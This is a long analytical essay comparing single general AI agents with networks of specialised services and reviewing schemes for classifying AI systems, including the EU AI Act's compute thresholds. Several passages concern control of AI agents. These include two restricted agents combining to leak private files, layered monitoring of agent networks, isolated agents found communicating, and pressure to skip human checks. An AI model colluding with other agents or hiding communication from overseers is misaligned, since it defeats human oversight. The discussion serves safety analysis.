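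The open models give some reason to expect specialised parts in the closed ones. Han and colleagues found similar divisions in six models from four families, and GPT-2 lacked the finer divisions, apparently because it couldn't do the tasks. If specialisation comes with ability, more capable models should have it too. But those six models date from 2024 and early 2025, none is a mixture of experts, and frontier developers now rely much more on training that rewards successful reasoning and action. That training could sharpen or blur the divisions.

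Fine-tuning gives better evidence of whether a network is modular than benchmark scores, which can't settle the question. Without access to GPT-4o's weights, Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service to change one behaviour and look for changes in others. Outsiders can use such a service to measure how far a change spreads, although they can't see which parts of the network were involved.

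If a developer says it has confined a dangerous capability to a set of parameters and deleted them, a failed request is poor evidence that the capability is gone, because the model may only be refusing. An evaluator with access to the weights could try to retrain the capability and compare the effort with what it takes to train a model that never had it.

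## One general agent or many specialised services

A system can be broad because one model does many things, or because many narrower systems divide the work. A hospital, for example, can treat almost any illness, although no single doctor there can. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, expected general AI to be more like a collection of specialised systems than a single broadly capable one.

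Most earlier writing on the dangers of advanced AI assumed a single agent that pursued its own goal and improved itself by rewriting its own program. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed an alternative called Comprehensive AI Services, in which a growing collection of services has general ability as a whole, but no single service needs to have it.

### How the services model works

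A service is a task that a system performs on request, such as translating a letter or planning a route. The collection of services becomes comprehensive because one of them is developing new ones. Suppose a vet wants to estimate tortoises' weights from photographs and no such service exists. A development service gets the required accuracy from the vet, collects photographs, trains and tests a model, and adds it to the collection. The new model can estimate weights but can't develop software.

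Drexler suggested that a system could match requests to services by describing both as lists of numbers, or vectors, and measuring how closely they point in the same direction:

$$\text{similarity}(q,k) = \frac{q \cdot k}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert}$$

Here *q* describes the request and *k* describes a service. In a simplified example, three numbers stand for how much a task involves language, law and images. A request to translate a contract might be (3, 2, 0). Its similarity is 0.83 to a general translator at (1, 0, 0), 0.99 to a legal translator at (2, 1, 0), and zero to an image classifier at (0, 0, 1). The request therefore goes to the legal translator. If no existing service is close enough, a request goes to a development service, which is slower and more expensive but can build a suitable one.

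Drexler intended "comprehensive" to mean the same as "general" in AGI, so by definition a complete set of services could do anything a single agent could. The open questions were which arrangement people would build and which would be safer.

### Why Drexler preferred services

Drexler thought services were more likely partly because they could develop through ordinary engineering. Researchers were already automating parts of AI development, such as the search for better network designs. As they automated more, AI would speed up its own progress without any program modifying itself. A self-improving agent would need all the same abilities in one system, and he couldn't see what customers would gain from combining them.

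He also pointed to human organisations, where chemists and accountants train separately because their subjects have little in common, and where a company would gain little by merging their daily work. He expected the same to hold for machines, writing that "Generality is a challenge, not a default". This was a fair description of AI in 2019, because separate networks recognised faces, played Go and translated French.

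The safety argument for specialised services relies on limiting each service's task and resources. A translation service may need extensive knowledge of history and psychology, but its job ends when it delivers the text, so it has no use for money or influence. Developers can restrict each service's information, memory and computing power, test it separately, and use independently built services to check its work for faults.

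Drexler acknowledged that services could still do harm by helping criminals, producing addictive entertainment or building the agents he was worried about. He saw no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents, and expected people to build AGI agents eventually unless someone prevented it. He hoped that powerful services would come first and help to control the agents.

### Tasks that do not divide

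The AI researcher Richard Ngo presented his main objection as a dilemma in *Comments on CAIS* (2019). He argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

Ngo's example of a task that is hard to divide was writing his critique. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind as he wrote, and the writing kept changing that impression. It isn't obvious how one service could understand the ideas and hand them to another that writes essays. Ngo accepted that a general system might have modules inside it, but he thought it would be uncompetitive to require that people specify the modules, or even understand them. UniAD is a compromise on this point, because its driving modules exchange learned numbers as well as producing readable output.

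Ngo also argued that people use the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need to read, reason and plan, it is cheaper to develop those abilities once. Suppose *n* services cost *s* each to build separately, while a general model costs *F* to build and *a* to adapt to each task. The general model is cheaper overall when

$$F + na < ns, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n > \frac{F}{s-a}$$

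If *F* is $1 billion, *s* is $10 million and *a* is $500,000, the general agent pays for itself at 106 tasks. For a thousand tasks, it costs $1.5 billion in total, while specialised services cost $10 billion.

Running costs can reverse the result for a very common task. If the general model costs five cents per request and the specialist costs one cent, the specialist recovers its extra $9.5 million after about 240 million requests. On these invented figures, a specialist makes sense for sorting a country's post, but not for a rare task such as estimating the weight of tortoises.

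Drexler largely accepted the point about shared abilities after large language models arrived. In 2023 he acknowledged that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas one general technology was now translating, summarising, writing code and answering medical questions. He also conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought and seemed likely to be developed. But he noted that developers still adapted these models to particular roles through further training and instructions. In his revised view, general ability makes specialisation easier. He still saw no persuasive case that a powerful single agent was more valuable or safer than an organised group of task-focused ones.

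### A manager that contracts out the work

A simpler version of the services model has a lead agent that sends parts of each request to specialised systems. For example, a language model that plays chess badly can pass the position to Stockfish and report the move Stockfish chooses. The combination plays better than any person, although the language model has not become any better at chess itself.

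Supporters of specialised services argue that they will remain useful even if general models could eventually match them. People can learn to multiply large numbers in their heads, but hardly anyone does, because calculators exist. A chess program's inputs, outputs and search procedure are designed for chess, and its rules prevent illegal moves. A company that rents such a program also avoids the cost of collecting data, training a model and finding its faults.

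The practical case for specialised services is strong for tasks with clear inputs and answers that are easy to check. It is weaker for Ngo's essay, because the manager would have to understand the whole argument to divide up the work, and delegating the writing might then gain little.

The manager is also the weakest point in Drexler's safety argument. Ngo pointed out that a system able to combine services for any purpose would need broad knowledge of the world and the ability to follow long-term plans. A manager with a harmful goal could use harmless specialists to achieve it. Drexler could reply that the manager might itself consist of limited services, but Ngo noted that the dispute then returns to whether a manager divided this way would be competitive.

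Ngo also expected companies to remove people from the arrangement. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI system's strategy or on how other systems carry it out, the company has little reason to keep one. It might then give the combined system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

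Human checks also take time. The economist Robin Hanson, in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), quotes Peter McCluskey's example of a search for a cancer cure. If people have to approve each smaller goal, a cure might arrive hours or months later than from a single agent. Waiting a few hours as a precaution would do little harm, but a delay of months could lead to many deaths and create strong pressure to skip the checks.

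### Hanson on firms and lumps

Hanson defended Drexler by comparing AI services with companies. He said the disagreement was about "lumpiness", meaning how much tasks come in large, indivisible pieces. Drexler's critics expected a large group of tasks that would be inefficient to split. Hanson compared this with Marx and Engels's prediction that capitalism would produce a few giant firms, which he said most scholars no longer expect of unregulated markets.

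Economists call a related question "make versus buy". A firm tends to make something itself when the work needs close coordination with its main decisions, or when a contract with an outside supplier would be hard to write. Otherwise it tends to buy. Hanson thought AI systems would face similar trade-offs and would need more internal structure as they grew.

The comparison explains why a language model uses a separate calculator, because the request is short, the answer is precise and the two hardly need to coordinate. It is less convincing as a reason to expect narrow models. People specialise partly because each person has to learn a subject separately. A chemist who also wants to be an accountant has to study for years, and so does every other chemist who wants the same. A developer can train one model in both subjects and then copy it with almost no extra work.

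Hanson's second argument, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), was that most progress comes from many small improvements. The speed of the best locomotives, for instance, rose fairly smoothly, with no single jump accounting for much of the total. He expected intelligence to require many tools, each less than fully general, so he thought it unlikely that one team would suddenly leap far ahead.

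This affects forecasts as well as the number of winners. Suppose an invention will take *T* years on average and requires *n* equal steps in sequence, each of which has a constant chance of being completed in any given year. The standard deviation of the total waiting time is

$$\sigma = \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Hanson used an average wait of 200 years as an illustration. If success depends on a single breakthrough, the standard deviation is also 200 years, and the chance of success in the next ten years is about 5%. If it depends on a hundred small steps, the standard deviation is only 20 years, and success within ten years is practically impossible.

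But smooth progress can narrow the uncertainty around an estimate without making the estimate correct. In the same interview, Hanson estimated that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. He relied partly on the judgement of experienced researchers, who had seen how many different problems a general system would have to solve. Their judgement was a poor guide to the next seven years, because language models improved at many of those problems at once.

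### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

A collection of services may be unsafe even if each service is safe on its own. For example, a company might let one agent read customers' files but not send email, and let another send email but not read the files. Each agent passes its own safety test, but if the first can write to a document that the second can read, the two together can send private files to strangers.

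Drexler recognised that interactions between services could produce behaviour like that of a dangerous agent, and called for research on how to avoid it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from Google DeepMind, focuses on this problem. It argues that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that is collectively general even though no single agent is.

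Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. A lead agent assigns one agent to find company filings, a second to extract the figures and a third to write code that analyses trends, and then combines the results. No agent can produce the report alone. They expect such networks to spread because the best general models are too expensive for most jobs, and because common communication standards make it easier for agents to find and use one another.

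The change could be gradual as agents acquire skills, or sudden if someone introduces a better coordinator. It might not need a coordinator, since agents could buy skills from each other. People could also fill gaps by doing narrow jobs, such as moving equipment, while the agents set the objectives. Tomašev and colleagues count this arrangement with people as patchwork AGI only in a weaker sense.

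*Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a population of agents to support the possibility of a sudden change. In the model, better routing or clearer communication can start coordination across the whole population while every agent stays the same, so tests of individual agents would miss the change. The model doesn't establish how likely this is in a real network.

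There would be no single system to test for patchwork AGI. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest looking for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve, across a wide enough range of subjects. They also recommend watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. Their proposed defences have four layers:

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
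|---|---|---|
| Market design | Limit harm through the rules agents trade under | A controlled environment with monitored exits; a fee for filling a shared database with near-duplicates |
| Safety of each agent | Set a minimum standard for taking part | A reliable off switch; resistance to malicious instructions |
| Monitoring | Catch behaviour that nobody predicted | Alerts for sudden jumps in a group's ability; independent human overseers |
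| Regulation | Hold people and companies responsible | Liability for groups of agents; insurance; limits on concentrated computing power |

Some of these measures have precedents. Stock exchanges pause trading when prices move too fast, and the proposed "circuit breakers" would similarly slow or stop agents when their activity surges. Agents could be required to deposit money before taking on risky work and lose it if they acted maliciously or negligently. The law already holds companies responsible for what their employees do together, and this could serve as a model for groups of agents.

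The layers work best if they fail for different reasons. If each of the four independently misses 10% of dangerous events, one event in 10,000 gets past them all. If they all miss the same events, that could rise to one in ten. Tomašev and colleagues therefore require that the layers' failures be uncorrelated, though they accept that many of the measures are not yet fully developed. They also warn that agents could overwhelm human checkers with requests, and that whoever controls the central safeguards could misuse them.

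They suggest that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can regulate the exchanges between agents without having to understand what happens inside a model. But overseers can regulate only the exchanges they can see. In 2026, supposedly isolated agents turned out to be communicating, which shows that a network may have links its operators didn't intend.

### How the forecasts look in 2026

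Drexler's expectation that broad ability would have to come from many narrow systems has held up worst. GPT-6 Astra proves mathematical results, writes software and operates office programs, and its successor can control a simulated robot with some success. Nobody assembled these abilities from separately trained services. Ngo's argument about shared faculties proved much more accurate, as did the critics' expectation that a single trained network would outperform more structured designs.

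However, the systems that now draft legal documents are largely the same general models that write code and solve mathematical problems. Ngo was too cautious on this point. He thought deep learning might replace most lawyers by imitating court documents without learning to reason in general ways, and that the same could happen in many other professions before a single superhuman AGI existed.

Drexler's description of how AI would improve was more accurate. AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research, but the resulting models reach customers through a separate process of training, testing and release. This is close to his picture of systems that help develop other systems without rewriting themselves.

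Drexler's claim that general agents would offer little extra value is harder to judge. Companies compete to sell agents that will attempt almost anything, and OpenAI promotes Astra as the probable beginning of AGI. But Drexler meant agents that would modify themselves without limit and pursue their own goals, and companies are not selling those. Their products work on tasks that users give them, although an instruction such as "polish these 328 worlds" is much more open-ended than his example of translating a text.

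Specialised systems are still used where the work is common, demanding or physical. Waymo's driving software, AlphaFold and Stockfish do jobs that customers would not currently give to a chatbot. General models also rely on search engines, calculators and code interpreters, much as the manager-and-specialists model predicts. Though the no-free-lunch theorem does not explain this division of work, the costs of training, running and checking each system explain much of it.

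The patchwork hypothesis has only partial support so far. In 2025 Tomašev and colleagues pointed out that most models failed at software tasks that take a person more than about three hours. Leading models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and one model with search and a code interpreter can fill every role in the financial-report example. Broad ability therefore appeared in single models before it appeared in networks of narrow ones. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents often stop helping once a single agent is fairly capable, which also counts against the idea that generality requires many agents.

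But a network of general agents could do things that none of its members can. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the next stage, in which many AGI agents form automated companies or whole economies with abilities far beyond those of any one agent. In that case, recommendations about monitoring groups of agents would still be useful even if the first AGI were a single model.

Some of the disagreement depends on what counts as one system. Suppose a company uses a general model to run a lead agent and nine subagents, which share a search engine, and a second model checks their work:

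| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Products the customer uses | 1 |
| Trained general models | 2 |
| Separately built components (two models and a search engine) | 3 |
| Agents doing the work | 10 |

Someone counting products would see one general agent, while someone counting working agents would see a team of the kind Drexler described in 2023. If the test of patchwork AGI is whether a group can do what no member can, the answer also depends on whether each member can use the search engine when tested alone.

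Even if each agent is counted separately, Drexler's safety argument doesn't apply, because it relied on differences between the services. The ten working agents run on the same model, so they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the model that checks their work may make some of them too.

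## Whether to classify on several dimensions

The label "general AI" fits both a single model and a team of ten agents, and "narrow AI" fits both MYCIN and a driverless taxi. An alternative to a single label is a profile, which rates a system separately on several dimensions. Researchers have proposed several such schemes, but most leave out how a system's parts fit together.

### Existing schemes

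Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate agents on four dimensions. Autonomy is how far an agent can act without direction. Efficacy is its power to affect its surroundings, and goal complexity is how well it can break a goal into subgoals and balance them. The fourth dimension, generality, has five levels above zero:

| Level | What the agent can do |
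|---|---|
| 1 | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | A closely related set of tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Several kinds of task that need different abilities |
| 4 | Most kinds of human cognitive task |
| 5 | All human cognitive tasks |

This scale has room for systems that fit neither column of the Levels of AGI grid, such as an assistant that handles only letters, scheduling and bookkeeping. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel used the four dimensions to rate four systems, including AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program:

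| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The efficacy rating combines two questions. One is how much the agent can change its environment, from slightly (1) to comprehensively (3). The other is whether that environment is simulated (1), reached only through people (2) or physical (3). For any agent that can do more than observe, the published grid amounts to

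$$\text{efficacy} = \text{impact} + \text{environment} - 1$$

An agent with complete control of a video game and a robot that can barely move anything therefore both get a 3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that the weighting may need adjustment. They also point out that a model's profile can change a lot when developers give it new tools.

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys five dimensions of agents, none of which is devoted to internal structure. It covers architecture only as one item under interaction with the environment, where it distinguishes agents that reason about an internal picture of the world, agents that react by fixed rules, and agents that do both.

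Triguero and colleagues classify general-purpose systems by both breadth and construction. A "closed-world" system handles several tasks, all known during training. An "open-world" system will meet new tasks later, often with little data to learn from. The categories for construction are single models and AI that designs or improves other AI. These describe where a system's range comes from, but not how its parts depend on each other. For example, an algorithm might design a neural network and then play no further part, so that customers use a single model.

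The LAPITHS framework appears to go further, since it scores structure alongside generality and performance. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, applied it to Centaur, a language model trained further on more than ten million decisions that people had made in psychology experiments. Centaur's developers had presented it as a candidate for a unified theory of human thinking. LAPITHS calculates how plausible a system is as a model of the mind:

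$$P = 0.5\,S + 0.25\,G + 0.25\,M$$

Da Pelo and colleagues scored Centaur on structure (*S*), generality (*G*) and how closely its performance matches people's (*M*). For structure, they took four requirements from theories of how people learn a game with two successive choices. Centaur met only one, remembering information from one choice to the next, which carried a sixth of the weight. It scored 0.17 for structure, 0.37 for generality and 0.96 for performance match, giving an overall score of 0.42.

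"Structure" here means resemblance to human thinking. Modularity would count only if the chosen theory required it, so a system with very separate modules could score zero on structure. The other two dimensions, performance and generality, are also unusual. The accuracy part of the performance score falls whether a system does better or worse than people. Half of the generality score is for sensing and movement, so a robot with full marks there and no other abilities would get 0.5 and outrank Centaur on generality.

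Da Pelo and colleagues also tested whether other language models could predict people's choices in the game without Centaur's special training. Given information about the game's rewards, the best of them had an average error of 0.54, compared with 0.51 for Centaur and 0.61 for a traditional psychological model. This supports the researchers' argument that similar behaviour can come from different mechanisms. But the close match depended heavily on the reward information. When they withheld the current round's reward from two of the models, the errors rose to between 0.67 and 0.69, compared with 0.69 for random guessing.

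### The five example systems

None of these schemes rates breadth, performance, modularity and dependence together. The table below does this for the five example systems. Low breadth means one task or a closely related set, and high breadth means most kinds of work done on a computer. Performance is low if the system is worse than skilled people, medium if it is about as good, and high if it is better. The ratings for modularity and dependence are judgements based on published descriptions.

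| System | Breadth | Performance | Modularity | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | Low: advice on blood infections and meningitis | Medium: about as good as Stanford specialists | Medium: developers could replace the medical rules, but the engine used them at every step | High: a wrong list of organisms could lead to the wrong drugs |
| Watson | Low: answered short written clues, though on almost any subject | High: beat two champions | High: scoring programs were easy to add or remove | Medium: scoring programs could make up for each other, but not for a failed search |
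| AlphaZero (chess) | Low: one game | High: beat Stockfish, which beats any person | Low: two main parts in constant exchange | High: the search relies on the network, which learns from the search |
| Waymo's driving software | Low: driving, in particular cities | High: fewer serious crashes than human drivers | Medium: separate components around one large model | Medium: components can train together, but a separate layer checks the path |
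| GPT-6 Astra as an agent | High: software, office work, mathematics and research | Mixed: 97.6% on hard mathematics, 41.4% on professional tasks | Medium: clear boundaries between model, harness and tools, but unknown inside the model | High: changing the harness moved its puzzle score by 36 points |

Some of these ratings are debatable. An engineer who cared only about whether the network could be replaced might rate AlphaZero's modularity as medium. Most of Astra's benchmark percentages don't compare it with people, so its performance rating isn't on quite the same scale as the others'.

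Two dimensions can vary separately if two systems match on one and differ on the other. MYCIN and AlphaZero are both narrow, but only AlphaZero is clearly better than human experts. Watson and AlphaZero are both narrow and outperform people, but they differ in modularity and dependence. MYCIN and Waymo's software have the same modularity rating but different dependence ratings.

Modularity and dependence are the hardest pair to separate, because weak interaction between components is part of the definition of a modular system. The two differ when a component, such as a car's emergency-stop unit, rarely communicates with the others but matters a great deal.

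Dimensions that can vary separately may still be correlated. Some tall people are light, but height still helps to predict weight. Five hand-picked systems can show that a combination is possible but not how common it is.

### What a single label hides

The strongest argument for several dimensions is that breadth alone is a poor guide to risk. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate ChatGPT-3.5 above Waymo for generality, but only Waymo's software drives a car that could hit someone. They also contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can make trades worth millions of dollars. Both cover the same subject, but the second adviser's mistakes take effect before anyone has reviewed them.

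MYCIN and AlphaZero are both labelled "narrow", but their parts depend on each other in different ways, which affects how much testing a change requires. If MYCIN's developers had replaced the procedure that chose drugs, their earlier tests of how well the system identified organisms would still have been valid. Replacing AlphaZero's network would change which moves the search examines, so its developers would have to test the whole program again.

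*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that "generality" has too many meanings. It lists eight, including the variety of tasks a system can do, the ability to be trained for any task, success on unfamiliar data and the variety of inputs and outputs. AlphaZero's training method is fairly general in that it can train networks for different tasks, but each trained network is very narrow in the variety of tasks it can do.

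They use "generality debt" to mean relying on a tool's flexibility to postpone deciding what it is for. Like financial debt, the postponed work grows over time. For example, engineers normally test a product under standard operating conditions, but a product that is supposed to work in any environment has none.

The paper describes five other problems that talk of AGI makes worse: a false impression of agreement, poor science based on vague concepts, value judgements presented as technical ones, goals adopted because of incentives or luck, and the exclusion of affected communities and other disciplines. One of its examples is a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. OpenAI's public definition of AGI doesn't mention profit.

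Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many different ones and involve more people in choosing them. They concede that they can't rule out that better definitions, such as Levels of AGI, could solve the problems with AGI as a goal. But they argue that people often adopt AGI as a goal because they want a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with pursuing many goals. They also think the term's cultural associations will encourage hype however carefully researchers define it.

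Their argument is mainly about what researchers should aim for. Someone who rejects AGI as a goal may still need to know how broad a system is. For classifying systems, the call for specific language is more useful than the warning about hype, because a company could also hype a profile by advertising only its best rating.

### The costs of more dimensions

An extra dimension adds little if it nearly always agrees with one already in use. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four profiles, efficacy and goal complexity have a correlation of 0.94, so either one closely predicts the other. Four systems are far too few to show that this holds in general, but the general factor in language models' benchmark scores is another reason to be wary of splitting performance into many ratings.

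The number of possible profiles also grows quickly. Five dimensions with five levels each give

$$5^5 = 3{,}125$$

combinations, and nobody could find an example of each or write a rule for it. But a profile doesn't need a name for every combination. Computer screens describe a colour with three numbers from 0 to 255, which allows about 16.8 million colours, and this works because each number has a meaning of its own. The number of combinations becomes a serious problem only if each one has different legal consequences.

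Errors are harder to avoid when a system is rated on several dimensions. If an assessor has an 80% chance of getting each of five ratings right, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all five right is only about 33%. Combining the ratings into a total can also make the result look more exact than it is. Centaur's combined score was 0.42, but it ranged from 0.32 to 0.51 when Da Pelo and colleagues changed the weights by 30%.

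A rough term may be enough for some purposes. In *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* (2026), the policy researcher Helen Toner compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud that people could point towards from far away without agreeing on its edges. In the early 2000s, the term usefully distinguished a distant aim from programs that filtered spam or recognised postcodes. She thinks the best systems are now inside the cloud, because they meet some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others.

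*Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near* makes the same point using the example of a holiday in New York. Travellers who live far away can agree to buy plane tickets without settling the details. As the trip gets closer, they have to decide whether they meant the state or the city, and then which theatre and which seats. The post concludes from current disagreement about AGI that it must be close. That doesn't necessarily follow, since people can also disagree because the term "AGI" was always vague or because they have money at stake.

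The details of a definition matter more when a system's abilities are uneven. Todd judged that the models of early 2026 were experts at coding tasks lasting several hours but worse than almost anyone at organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom. Those models would have met a definition based on such coding tasks but not one based on that kind of organising. Toner suggests that people who expect AI to bring a major change should name the milestone they have in mind, such as AI that fully automates AI research or that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

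The rough distinction still has some value. The writer Robin Sloan, quoted by Willison (2026), defends the word "general" because earlier landmark systems, from the perceptron of the 1950s to AlphaFold, were each trained for a particular purpose. Language models broke that pattern, and "general" marks that difference. The rough distinction is enough to tell GPT-6 Astra from a spam filter without four ratings. But a company deciding whether to let Astra run its accounts needs to know how well Astra handles accounts and what happens when the harness changes, which the word "general" doesn't cover.

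### Capability against structure

Morris and colleagues would leave modularity and dependence out of any definition of AGI. The first of the six principles behind their levels of AGI is that a definition should focus on what a system can do, not how it does it. The other five are to include both breadth and performance, leave out physical tasks, judge potential instead of actual use, choose tasks that people value in real life, and describe a path instead of a single endpoint.

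The first principle makes sense because it would be arbitrary to call one system general and another narrow based on their internal structure if both did the same tasks equally well. Without this principle, a critic could deny that any machine was general just by showing that it worked differently from a brain. Capabilities are also easier for outsiders to test than the internal workings of a commercial model.

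A test result describes how one version of a system performed on the tasks it was given. Knowing the system's structure can help predict how it will perform on other tasks or after a change. For instance, one could tell from Watson's design, but not from its overall accuracy, that better scoring couldn't recover answers its search had missed.

David Parnas described two designs for an indexing program that could run identically, although one was much easier to change. A classification based only on capabilities would miss this difference, which is important if ease of correction matters.

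Structure can also mislead. The experts in a mixture of experts may not specialise in recognisable subjects, and the layer where a fact seems to be stored isn't always the best place to edit it. A rating based on a diagram or a component's name should therefore count for less than one based on an experiment.

In the case of dependence, the experiment can itself be a test of capability. An engineer measures the system's performance *P*, changes one component and measures it again:

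$$D = \frac{P_{\text{before}} - P_{\text{after}}}{P_{\text{before}}}$$

Suppose the engineer switches Astra from the harness that preserved its reasoning on ARC-AGI-3 to the standard one. At maximum reasoning effort, its score falls from 98.6% to 62.7%, so *D* is about 36%. At low effort, it falls from 98.0% to 17.5%, so *D* is about 82%. A dependence rating therefore has to include which component changed and under what conditions. The rating doesn't require looking inside the model, so it is compatible with much of the reasoning behind Morris and colleagues' principle.

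Assessing modularity usually requires more access to a system than assessing breadth does. Morris and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that measures of process may become relevant to future definitions as researchers learn more about how networks work internally. Until then, it makes sense to decide whether a system is general without considering its structure, and to consider structure when deciding how to test or repair the system.

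### Classification in law

The European Union's AI Act uses breadth to define a general-purpose AI model, which is one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks (Open Future, 2025). A 2022 draft instead listed functions such as image and speech recognition. Triguero and colleagues report that critics found that draft far too inclusive, because a simple image-recognition system would have qualified.

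The Act's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025. Shortly before, the European Commission published guidelines on which models the duties cover, but Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that "significant generality" remained undefined. The guidelines use an indirect test instead. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

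The Commission chose that threshold because it is typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large dataset. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* traces the choice of a billion parameters to a passage in the Act that associates that size with significant generality. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. A model with a billion parameters would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, and one with ten billion after about 1.7 trillion. The test measures model size multiplied by the amount of training data, which is related to breadth but isn't the same.

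The law firm Freshfields notes that the guidelines exclude models limited to narrow tasks, such as transcribing speech or sharpening images, even if they exceed the threshold. A model below the threshold can still qualify if it is broad enough. The draft guidelines set a lower threshold, 10²², so the final version presumes fewer models to be general. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the final threshold and another 126 that might exceed it.

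Above a second threshold, 10²⁵ operations, a model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and its developer takes on extra duties concerning systemic risk and must notify the Commission within two weeks. Of the five example systems, only Astra clearly counts as general-purpose, and it has very probably passed the second threshold too. If each of the 100,000 chips that Jensen Huang mentioned did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, they would reach 10²⁵ in about 28 hours.

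A developer can estimate computing power before training ends, without anyone having to agree on a list of tasks. But computing power will become a worse guide to breadth as training becomes more efficient. The compact, fast-learning machine that Joscha Bach would consider truly intelligent might fall below both thresholds.

The rule for modified models has a similar weakness. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the change is significant. The usual sign is that the change used more than a third of the original training computation. Jan Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o misbehave on subjects unrelated to its new training data with only 6,000 examples, which would have taken a tiny fraction of that computation. Adding new tools can also make a system much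 broader without any training.

In 2022, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a framework that classifies AI systems on five dimensions: people and planet, economic context, data and input, AI model, and task and output. A hospital's diagnostic program and a shop's product recommender could use similar models and still have very different profiles, because the framework also covers who is affected and in which industry.

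The OECD's profile is much more informative than a count of operations, but it doesn't by itself impose duties on anyone. If it did, each heading would give companies another boundary to dispute. A law can reasonably use one or two simple tests to decide which developers must come forward, and a fuller profile to decide what they must then examine. The EU's thresholds work fairly well for deciding who must come forward, but they don't show whether a model's tools, connections or later modifications have changed what a system can do.

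### Criteria for settling AGI claims

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposes rating definitions of AGI as high, partial or low on five criteria. The first is whether competent people can test the definition and agree on the result. The others are whether it requires breadth across tasks fixed in advance, specifies whether the system must act autonomously, identifies whom or what to compare the system with, and gives results that remain comparable over time.

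| Definition | Testable | Requires breadth | Clear on autonomy | Clear comparison | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's economic definition | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Ten-ability score | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

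A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who decides whether a system has met it, who benefits from the verdict, whether outsiders can check or appeal the verdict, and who can revise the definition. Aguilera Briones doesn't calculate a total because it would conceal the disagreements that the method is meant to reveal. He also uses only three levels, to avoid false precision.

He did all the scoring himself, and at least one rating is questionable. He gives OpenAI's definition only a partial mark for autonomy because its position is "unstated", yet the definition begins with "highly autonomous systems". A partial mark might be fair, since "highly" is vague, but a second assessor could easily have disagreed.

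He tested the method on the claim that models are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. The ten-ability score also uses a well-educated adult as its standard, but requires a system to match that person on every ability. The claim therefore applies the same standard to a much easier test. Only the first definition in the table could support the claim on the evidence from 2024 and 2025. Some of that evidence is out of date. For example, the best competition entry on ARC-AGI-2 had solved 24% of the puzzles, but Astra has since done far better on ARC-AGI-3.

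The same criteria help in judging the announcements of September 2026. Huang offered no definition, so his claim fails the first criterion. OpenAI's definition compares AI with human workers but doesn't specify which jobs count, how much supervision is allowed or what share of work counts as "most". OpenAI also wrote the definition, can revise it and stood to benefit from the verdict. Astra may still be AGI, but independent judges would need the missing details to decide.

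The table of five example systems would also do badly as a public standard. It doesn't fix a list of tasks or rate autonomy, and different assessors could reach different ratings. Aguilera Briones's criteria are for definitions that must produce public verdicts, and he accepts that people who only want a shared vocabulary can tolerate more vagueness. The table could help an engineer decide which parts of a system to retest, though a court could not use it to rule on whether a contract's AGI clause had taken effect.
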